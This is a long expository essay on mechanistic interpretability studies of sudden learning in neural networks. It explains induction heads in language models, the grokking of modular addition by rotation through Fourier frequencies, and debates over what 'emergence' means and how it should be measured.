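# Induction heads and grokking as mechanistic explanations of sudden learning

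## Sudden learning and what it would take to explain it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time, and performance usually improves gradually too. Sometimes, though, an ability appears in a phase change, a short stretch of training in which the network's behaviour changes much faster than before or after. Two studies are the standard attempts to explain a phase change mechanistically, by working out what the network's internal parts compute and how they combine.

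One study concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Early in training, text more than a few dozen words back hardly improves a model's predictions. Then, over a short stretch of training, the model becomes much better at using this earlier text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked this change to small components that complete repeated patterns. The other study concerns a far smaller network that learns a kind of addition. It memorises the sums in its training set but fails on nearly all others, then begins to get the unseen sums right thousands of training steps later. Generalising to unseen examples long after fitting the training examples perfectly is called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how the trained network does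 the addition.

Both cases remain relevant. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still uses induction heads as its case study in three chapters.

### Training, loss and memorisation

Both networks are transformers, the design behind most modern language models, and take their input as a string of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a fragment of one. In the addition network, each number from 0 to 112 is a token, and so is the equals sign. Nothing about the token for 12 shows that it comes after 11, so the network can learn how the 113 numbers relate only from the sums.

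For each prediction, a transformer gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the transformer gave to the correct answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on the training examples.

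A network can reach a low training loss by memorisation, so researchers hold back some examples as test data. Nanda and colleagues used modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because the count starts again at twelve. In their task the count starts again at 113, so 100 plus 50 makes 37. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, they used 30%, about 3,830, for training and the rest for testing. A network that had only memorised the training answers would get every training sum right but only one in 113 test sums, no better than guessing.

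Many combinations of weights fit the same training examples, and weight decay influences which one the network learns. It shrinks every weight slightly at every step, whatever the examples are. With the hyperparameters that Nanda and colleagues used, each weight shrinks by a thousandth per step and keeps its size only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. So even when a network already answers every training sum correctly, weight decay still pushes it towards a solution that does the same job with smaller weights.

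### Inside a transformer

Both studies rely on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The network first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding (128 numbers in the addition network). The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each position in the text. Every later part reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. Finally, a set of weights called the unembedding converts the total into logits.

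Two kinds of components read from the residual stream and add to it. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. Researchers can study which token a head reads from separately from what it copies. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It passes the residual stream through a set of simple units called neurons, which in the addition network output zero unless their input is positive. This cutoff at zero lets the layer compute things that adding and scaling alone cannot.

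The addition network has a single layer, with four attention heads followed by an MLP of 512 neurons. Olsson and colleagues studied models with one to forty layers, the largest with 13 billion weights. Some of the small ones have no MLP layers, which makes them worse language models but much easier to analyse, because information from earlier text can reach them only through attention heads, whose contributions are nearly just added together. A circuit is a connected set of attention heads, neurons or other components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

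### The discovery of the two phenomena

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered late generalisation and gave it that name. They trained small transformers on part of the table for a mathematical operation and tested them on the missing entries. In their leading example, division modulo 97 with half the table for training, the network got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps. It made almost no progress on the missing entries until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

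The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For one table, built from the ways of reordering five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on 25–30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plentiful data, the training and test curves tended to rise together, so there was hardly any grokking. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried. They left it out of their best-known run, on division, because they wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. On some tables the network never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the entries. Power and colleagues did not work out how the successful networks got their answers, but when they plotted the output weights of networks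 trained on modular addition, the numbers sometimes lay around a circle. Nanda and colleagues later found that their own network performs modular addition by rotation.

Researchers soon produced grokking in other settings. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to a mismatch between training and test loss. Plotted against the overall size of the weights, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped, so a network with large weights can fit its training data while its weights are still far from the size at which it would generalise. Guided by this, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of arithmetic task where Power and colleagues had found it. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical methods that have no layers or attention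 heads. An account of attention heads and neurons can therefore explain at most how one kind of network groks one kind of task, not grokking in general.

Elhage and colleagues first described and named induction heads, in two-layer models without MLP layers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if "Privet Drive" has appeared in a text, the head makes "Drive" more likely after the next "Privet". Olsson and colleagues then studied induction heads in 34 transformers and hypothesized that they might account for most in-context learning in large models, though they called their evidence for this preliminary and indirect. They also compared the phase change they observed to grokking, and believed they had given the first mechanistic account of any phase change in machine learning.

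### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's improvement from the text it is given, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways, and the choice between them affects how much the induction-head result explains.

The better-known measure is few-shot accuracy. The prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the researcher counts how often the model gets the next one right. The alternative ignores tasks and looks at how prediction improves along a text. Olsson and colleagues chose this one, and their version, with the sign arranged so that higher is better, is

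token-loss difference = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token),

averaged over many texts. A difference of 0.4 nats, roughly the level their models reach, means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues preferred the measure because it covers everything a model gains from context and doesn't depend on anyone's selection of tasks. They acknowledged the price, which is that it fails to isolate any particular behaviour.

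Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy can change very differently as models grow. Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same token-loss difference in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion weights, because larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure starts. By contrast, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a few-shot arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion weights. The token-loss difference barely reflects whatever makes large models good at few-shot arithmetic, so an explanation of it needs further evidence before it counts as an explanation of few-shot learning.

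### Abrupt, unpredicted, irreducible

Both studies present their jump as "emergent" behaviour. Nanda and colleagues use the term for qualitatively new capabilities that arise from more parameters, training data or training steps. Olsson and colleagues use it more loosely, but also for abilities that form as models grow or train for longer. Wei and colleagues use a narrower definition based on size, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so their graphs compare separate models. The two mechanistic studies can follow a single network through training and examine copies saved before and after the jump, which makes it much easier to find out what changed.

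The word "emergence" is used for three different ideas. The most common is abruptness. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that most of the roughly 100 papers covered in one survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), equate emergence with a discontinuous appearance of abilities. How abrupt a change looks depends on what one plots. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, the score jumps from 3% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities are artifacts of this kind of measurement, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents their argument as the main challenge to sudden emergence. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved smoothly on six tasks while accuracy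 stayed flat. They argued that harsh scoring is at best a partial explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get entirely right.

That dispute matters less for the two cases here because both sudden changes appear in the loss, a smooth measure that is supposed to make such jumps disappear. Olsson and colleagues see their phase change as a bump in the training loss, and in the addition network the test loss drops suddenly.

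An ability can also be unpredicted, which depends as much on the forecasters as on the network. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on a test of word meaning when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later beat chance on the test at 540 billion weights, so more scale had been enough.

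Philosophers often mean something much stronger by "emergence", that the behaviour of the whole is irreducible to its parts. C. D. Broad's 1925 criterion, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, is that nobody could deduce the properties of the whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls this strong emergence and uses "weak emergence" for what is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles.

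A bottom-up explanation can remove irreducibility entirely, because if someone derives a network's answers from its weights, the answers are deducible from the parts. A computer that runs the network already gets from weights to answers, so what the explanation adds is a derivation short enough for a person to follow. An explanation cannot remove abruptness, since the learning curve stays steep however well anyone understands it. But it can add a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before and during the jump and is causally linked to it, so that the jump no longer seems to come from nothing. An explanation removes unpredictability only if it yields forecasts, and Nanda and colleagues concede that they have no general way to tell beforehand when a phase change will come.

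Krakauer and colleagues would object to this framing. For them, emergence requires a new, simpler description of the system that still predicts its behaviour without the underlying details. It does not require a discontinuity, and outside behaviour alone can never establish it. On that view, finding a compact algorithm inside a network would be evidence for emergence. The disagreement is partly about what the word means, but it shows that a behaviour can be both explained and emergent.

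### Four claims that need separate evidence

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) write that philosophers of science expect a mechanistic explanation to identify the parts of a system, how they interact, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. A complete list of the matrix multiplications in a language model would be accurate but would explain nothing. Millière and Buckner also write that one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed.

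A mechanistic explanation of sudden learning may make up to four claims. The most basic is that the trained network performs a certain computation, such as adding numbers by rotation. The evidence for this claim is in the network's weights and the activations they produce.

Showing when the computation formed requires copies of the network saved during training. The finished weights would look the same whether the circuit was complete long before the jump or appeared well after it.

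A mechanistic explanation also claims that the computation produces the behaviour. Millière and Buckner compare decodable information in a network to block letters thrown into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. A circuit might likewise be present without contributing to the behaviour. Even a circuit that forms just as the behaviour appears may not be its cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads and better use of context could both result from some third change, such as the network learning to combine its layers. The direct test is ablation, which removes or replaces part of the computation to see what depends on it.

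Finally, an explanation may claim to hold for other networks. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLP layers, but only medium and correlational in large models. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm when they varied the number of layers, the share of training data and the prime modulus, but they describe their progress measures as specific to small networks on one algorithmic task.

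## What the finished networks compute

The claim that a trained network performs a certain computation is the easiest of the four to check. The weights no longer change, so a researcher can follow a single input from the embedding to the logits.

### The induction circuit

At every position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream, each of which is a list of numbers. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and attends most to the positions whose keys match best. It then copies a transformed version of their values to the current position.

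Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights how a two-layer model without MLP layers completes a repeated phrase. For example, a text might contain "Privet Drive" and later "Privet" again, with each word a single token. The first layer contains a previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. At "Drive", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Privet". The second layer contains the induction head. When the text reaches "Privet" again, this head's query represents "Privet". The key at "Drive" also represents "Privet", because it is computed from what the previous-token head wrote. The query and key match, so the induction head attends to "Drive". The value there carries the identity of "Drive", which the unembedding converts into a higher logit for that token.

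In this arrangement, called K-composition, a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output. A one-layer model cannot do this, because its key at "Drive" would contain no information about the previous token. One-layer models learn cruder rules, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Each rule applies to three particular tokens, A, B and C, and makes C more likely after B if A appeared earlier. The induction circuit works with any tokens, even in random sequences unlike any training text.

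Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens that repeats. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token when it last appeared (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying). This definition concerns only behaviour, so they could also apply it to large models with MLP layers.

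Elhage and colleagues could check both properties in the weights of their two-layer model. Multiplying the matrices between an attended token and the logits gives a table of how much attending to each token raises the logit of every possible next token. In a copying head, tokens mostly raise their own logits, and the table's eigenvalues are mostly positive. A similar table for the attention scores shows whether a head attends to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token. All the induction heads scored close to the maximum on both, although Elhage and colleagues were not confident that eigenvalues are the best test of copying.

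GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour through another mechanism, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares with the first. In this second mechanism, the early head is a duplicate-token head. At the second "Privet", it finds the first one and copies its position, say 12. The induction head builds its query from that position, shifts it forward by one, and attends to position 13, where "Drive" is. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output goes into the query. It requires position information in the residual stream, which the models Olsson and colleagues trained did not have.

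The two-head explanation leaves out a good deal, even for a small attention-only model. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested it on a two-layer model trained on web text in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They kept the real input on the paths that matter to the induction heads under this explanation and fed unrelated text into the heads' other paths. A score of 0% means that the explanation does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% means that the loss on every token stays the same. The simple circuit scored 28%. Some first-layer heads attend to their own position and pass on a second copy of the current token, which the induction heads also use. Allowing for this raised the score to 49%. The explanation of the keys hardly improved, which suggests that the heads match on more than one preceding token. This is plausible because a longer match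 is better evidence that a phrase is repeating.

The two-head circuit is a simplified description of a real mechanism in small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues write that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. Finding an induction head in a large language model shows what the head does on repeated text, but the claim that the same circuit produces this behavior is an extrapolation from the small models.

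### Addition by rotation

The addition network has an MLP layer, but its task is so regular that Nanda and colleagues could describe nearly everything it does. They call the method the Fourier multiplication algorithm. It places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle and adds them by adding angles. A frequency k fixes the spacing, so that each step of one number turns k/113 of the way round. With w = 2πk/113, the embedding represents the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

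cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This last quantity reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. The network never has to subtract 113, because doing so would only rotate the angle by whole turns, leaving the quantity the same.

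For example, 100 + 30 is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 lies 44/113 of the way round the circle and 30 lies 81/113 of the way round. These add up to 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113, and 17 also lies at 12/113. But 25 lies at 11/113, so on this frequency alone it scores 0.9985 and 17 scores 1. The network could separate them only by making its logits very large. It avoids this by adding up several frequencies. The table gives the scores for the correct answer and two wrong ones if the network's five frequencies have equal weight (the real network weights them unequally).

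| Frequency | Answer 17 | Answer 25 | Answer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.9938 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.9904 | 0.9616 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.8187 | 0.3406 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.9861 | 0.9449 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.4177 | −0.6510 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

At frequency 35, the answers 17 and 25 are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which removes most of 25's score. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 33 and 1, each get about half of 17's score.

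### The evidence in the weights

If the network works like this, its weights should contain waves of only a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding has appreciable size at just six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of them, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single matrix maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce that matrix with an error under 0.55% of its size. Along those directions, the neurons' activations follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as the algorithm requires, with 93–98% of the variance explained.

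The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 sums, about 1.4 million in all. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), each with one adjustable coefficient, explains 95% of their variance. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using products of sines and cosines at one frequency explains over 85% of the variance.

The account was weakest in explaining where those products come from. An attention head can multiply because its output is an attention weight times a value, and both can vary as waves. Two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two mostly strengthen the waves supplied by the embedding. The MLP neurons must therefore do much of the multiplying, although they only add up their inputs and set negative sums to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons contain the products but didn't explain how setting negative sums to zero creates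 them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation in which each neuron receives one wave that peaks at a particular value of a and another that peaks at a particular value of b. If the peaks are at 100 and 30, the neuron is most active for 100 + 30, and its output weights give the highest scores to 17 and the numbers near 17 on that frequency's circle. The neuron is also active for many other sums, for which those answers may be wrong. Across many neurons with different peaks, these errors cancel and leave the wave cos(w(a+b−c)), so no single neuron has to multiply anything. The model very closely fits the first layer of the networks trained for the paper, but in deeper transformers, describing some neurons in later layers also requires product terms.

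### Whether other networks use the same algorithm

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four used rotation, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies (one used 2, 9, 19 and 31). The wave formula's fit varied more when they changed the training method. They trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. Some of these used eight or nine frequencies, and the formula explained only 71–74% of the variance in their logits.

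Zhong and colleagues found a bigger difference in 2023. By McCracken and colleagues' account of that work, some networks use a "clock" circuit, the rotation just described, and others use a "pizza" circuit. Both place the inputs on a circle. After the attention layer, a clock circuit has computed the point at the summed angle, while a pizza circuit has computed the average of the two input points. This average lies in the direction of half the summed angle, so it carries information about the sum. However, it moves towards the centre as the inputs move apart, and is close to zero when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Which circuit forms depends on the training hyperparameters, and a single network can contain both.

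A related dispute concerns tasks other than addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that rotation is a special case of a method for any finite group, meaning any finite set of operations that can be combined and undone. In this method, the network assigns each operation a matrix, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. They tested this on the 120 ways of reordering five objects and found that two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

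Stander and colleagues trained networks on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded in 2024 that the networks use cosets instead. A coset is a set of operations that agree in some respect, such as all reorderings that put the first object in third place. A network can identify the answer by finding several cosets that contain it, without multiplying any matrices. McCracken and colleagues, whose theory favours cosets, say that this refutes the claim that the matrix method is universal. If they are right, a formula can fit a network's logits well even though the network computes them another way. Nanda and colleagues' 95% also measures how well a formula fits the logits, so it needs the support of what they found in the weights.

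McCracken and colleagues argue that all these circuits carry out the same abstract algorithm. They liken it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders on division by smaller numbers. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The modulus 113 is prime, so it cannot be factored this way, but each frequency still groups numbers approximately. At frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 17 on the circle are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. At frequency 35, the nearest are 59 and 88. If the answer is 17, each frequency narrows it to one of these neighbourhoods, and only 17 is at the centre of all of them. The theory implies that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their clock, pizza and plain MLP networks all followed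 that trend.

Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends on the level of description. If the phrase means using the same frequencies, even two runs of the same training program differ. If it means performing the same sequence of operations, a clock and a pizza differ. If it means narrowing down the answer with overlapping sets of numbers, all the networks McCracken and colleagues examined use the same algorithm, and they conjecture that this extends to all mathematical groups. But because this last description covers both a clock and a pizza, it can't be used to predict what the attention layer in either will hold.

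Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, raises the same problem for language models. He suggests comparing circuits by what they do, when they form, where they are, how their parts connect and what shape they have in the weights. He considers induction heads a promising case because they correspond across models on all but the last of these. The GPT-2 mechanism complicates the claim about how the parts connect, since its induction head works with a duplicate-token head instead of a previous-token head.

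### Multiplication and other tasks

Modular multiplication at first seemed to need a different algorithm. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 used all frequencies about equally, rather than a small set of key frequencies. They also moved parts of networks that had learned addition into networks learning multiplication. The embedding hindered learning, but the attention and MLP layers sped it up when training data was scarce. This suggested that the two tasks need different representations of numbers but perhaps a similar way of combining them.

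*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) explains this by the order in which the numbers are listed. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. Nguyen listed the numbers by exponent and looked for waves again. In this order, the embedding had four key frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network multiplies by rotation, with the numbers arranged around the circle according to their exponents. Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes and, modulo 113, in about 80% of runs.

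Rotation also appears in a very different kind of network, an image generator. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one on addition modulo 23, with the letters A to W standing for the numbers. Given pictures of two letters, it draws the letter for their sum. When each letter always had the same picture, the network used four main frequencies and combined them using the same trigonometric identities. Furuta and colleagues, however, found no clear pattern for polynomials that do not factorise, which their networks failed to grok.

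These experiments do not establish how large language models add. Ordinary sums do not wrap around at 113, and a model that reads numbers digit by digit has to carry. A one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on five-digit sums learned the six digits of the answer at different times, which looks more like learning several skills than learning one rotation. Kim and colleagues leave open how far their mechanism extends beyond modular addition.

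### Why these two cases were favourable

The modular addition task has only 12,769 possible inputs, all with known answers, so Nanda and colleagues could check their account on every one. Induction is almost as easy to test, because a repeated random sequence isolates it from anything else the model has learned about language. Both algorithms are short enough to describe in a paragraph.

Fourier analysis, the standard method for finding waves in data, was already available and is well suited to modular addition. It also works for modular multiplication, but the few key frequencies stand out only when the numbers are put in the right order. For most abilities of a language model, nobody knows in advance which ordering or which mathematics would reveal the structure.

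Although the networks were small, analyzing them took what Nanda and colleagues call significant manual effort, and they concluded that larger models would require automated methods. A few months later, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that small models are a good guide to large ones only if networks trained on similar tasks reliably arrive at similar circuits, and that otherwise the field should turn to scalable, more automated techniques. Their results were mixed, since the general method recurred but the particular circuits varied from run to run.

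Even modular addition is not fully explained. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks without a trainable embedding learn every available frequency, but that adding an embedding or another layer cuts the number to a handful. They do not know why, and they see such gaps in a well-studied task as a sign that the field urgently needs new tools. A complete explanation can also be too long to grasp as a whole. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of one-layer attention-only models to understanding a large database, where they know how it works but it contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind at once.

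## What happens during training

To find out when a computation forms, researchers save copies of a network at successive points in training, called checkpoints, and make the same measurements on each. Olsson and colleagues did this for their 34 transformers, and Nanda and colleagues did it for the addition network.

### The phase change in language models

At each checkpoint, Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference and scored every attention head for prefix matching. In models with at least two layers, the token-loss difference was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, which was perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models.

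The training loss also shows a bump, the only point in training where the curve briefly became steeper instead of continuing to flatten. The loss is averaged over so many tokens that the effect of most individual abilities, such as arithmetic, would be too small to see, so a visible bump means that the model's predictions changed widely. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rose much.

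Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Most of the differences involved repetition. The models split "The Dursleys" into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". After the phase change, a model predicted "leys" much better, because the same sequence had appeared earlier in the passage. But it became worse at predicting what followed "Mrs" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model now predicted the "D" of "Dursley".

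The mistake is better evidence of copying than the improvement is. Any better language model might predict "leys" correctly more often, but a model that has started copying earlier sequences should also make new errors where the text departs from them. This example is only one passage, though, and Olsson and colleagues call this part of their evidence anecdotal.

### Other explanations for the coincidence

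The timing evidence is detailed for the small models, because Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each, about one every 50 million tokens. For the large models they had only about 15, one each time the number of training steps doubled. In most of the large models, the phase change happened mostly between two neighbouring checkpoints, at 2.1 billion and about 4.3 billion tokens, so the data cannot show whether the induction heads formed slightly before or slightly after the models got better at using context.

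The training schedule is another possible cause. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues give an earlier range for the phase change, about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was still increasing until 1.5 billion tokens. However, the small one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change, so the schedule alone cannot explain it.

The other main alternative is that learning to combine layers produced both the induction heads and the better use of context. One-layer models are less useful for testing this, because they have no layers to combine and so would lack the phase change under either explanation. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an intervention.

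The mechanism may change during training even if the token-loss difference stays constant. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling, so the loss at the 500th must fall just as much to keep the gap at 0.4 nats. Reducing the loss further is probably harder once it is lower, and may need other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

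### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The addition network trains on all its training sums at every step, so each step is one epoch, or full pass through the training data. It soon gets every training sum right, but its test accuracy rises only after about 10,000 epochs. To find out what happens in between, Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures based on the rotation algorithm. Both treat the logits as patterns over all pairs of inputs and split those patterns into waves.

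**Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low if the rotation circuit can give the right answers on its own.

**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums after deleting only the key-frequency waves. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting a few should raise the loss only slightly. The loss should rise much more if the network relies on rotation.

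Together, the two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high, nearly flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During memorisation, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is learning the answers without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the training and test curves barely move, but the excluded loss rises because the network increasingly uses rotation for sums it had already memorised. The sum of its squared weights falls at the same time, which suggests that weight decay drives the switch from memorisation to rotation, since rotation gives the same answers with smaller weights.

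Test performance does not improve yet because the memorised solution still contributes to the logits. On a training sum, memorisation and rotation both favour the correct answer. On an unseen sum, the correct answer is not stored, and memorisation can favour a wrong one. Suppose rotation puts the correct answer 5 points ahead in the logits, but memorisation adds 12 points to a wrong answer. The wrong answer then leads by 7 points, making it about 1,100 times as probable as the correct one. If weight decay shrinks the 12 points to 3, the correct answer leads by 2 points and is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. A gradual decline in the memorised part can therefore change the test results quickly.

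Restricted loss, which is measured with the interference removed, supports this explanation because it starts to fall thousands of epochs before the test loss does. But its slope changes when grokking begins, so the rate at which the circuit itself improves also changes then.

Nobody could have used these measures to predict the jump. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network, and another run would have ended with different ones, so nobody would have known at epoch 5,000 which frequencies to keep. They also tracked the Gini coefficient, which measures how far the weights are concentrated in a few frequencies and doesn't require knowing which ones. But it rises sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss is already dropping.

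In the grokking study, the jump looks sudden because the network slowly replaces one mechanism with another while the usual curves are flat. The induction study mainly identifies the mechanism that appears. Its prefix-matching scores rise as abruptly as the token-loss difference, so they do not reveal a slower underlying process, and why induction heads form in a burst remains an open question.

### Whether the jumps come from the measure

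In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged claims of sudden abilities by comparing models of different sizes, not by tracking one model through training. When GPT-3 models add four-digit numbers, the share of completely correct answers jumps with model size. The same outputs improve smoothly if each answer gets partial credit based on how many of its tokens need correcting. Small models may also seem to score zero because the test has too few questions to catch their rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

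Neither part of this objection explains the two jumps, because the jumps also appear in the loss. Each answer in the addition task is a single token, so the network does not have to get a long string entirely right. Nanda and colleagues also tested the network on all of the roughly 8,900 sums outside the training set, so the test results have no sampling error.

The choice of score can affect when a jump appears to happen. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) tracked several measures of induction in a model with 125 million weights. All changed abruptly, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others. Accuracy counts only the model's top prediction, so it stays the same even if the correct token rises from last place among 50,257 to second.

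Other researchers have also found sharp changes under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training on multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only once the model's overall loss had fallen below a certain level, even when performance was measured by the probability given to the correct choice. This is evidence of a threshold in loss, but it does not necessarily mean that performance changes abruptly over time. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks that learned addition from different random starting points fell into separate groups when tested on longer sums, even under a continuous measure of error.

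Schaeffer and colleagues' broader point, that suddenness depends on what one measures, does apply to grokking. Test loss drops suddenly, while restricted loss starts falling much earlier. But researchers had to work out how the network adds before they could choose restricted loss as a measure.

### What forms before a network generalises

Three studies from 2026 look more closely at the period before the jump. All three mainly use networks with one hidden layer of neurons and no attention heads, which are simpler than those Nanda and colleagues used.

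Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained such networks on addition modulo 97. In most neurons, the input weights formed nearly square waves, and the output wave peaked at the sum of the input waves' peak positions. Swaroop took a checkpoint from the moment each network first got 99% of its training sums right. At that point the networks got essentially no unseen sums right. He then read off each neuron's main frequency and the positions of its waves, and built a new network from perfect waves with the same frequencies and positions. The new networks got about 85% of unseen sums right.

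The result is more striking for networks that never generalised. When Swaroop gave 30% of the training sums wrong answers, the networks finished training with 0.40% accuracy on unseen sums, below the 1% expected from guessing. Idealised versions of these networks reached 95.8%. Idealising random weights in the same way gave only chance accuracy, so the information must have come from training.

But the procedure also makes every wave clean and equally strong, unlike the waves in the trained networks. When Swaroop kept the learned wave heights and the neurons' learned offsets, the accuracy of reconstructions from early checkpoints fell to 37–63%. The weights therefore contain most of the right frequencies and positions, but this does not show that the network uses them to answer. That fits with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the key frequencies contribute little during memorisation. The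 reconstruction also failed for networks with tanh neurons, whose waves follow a slightly different rule.

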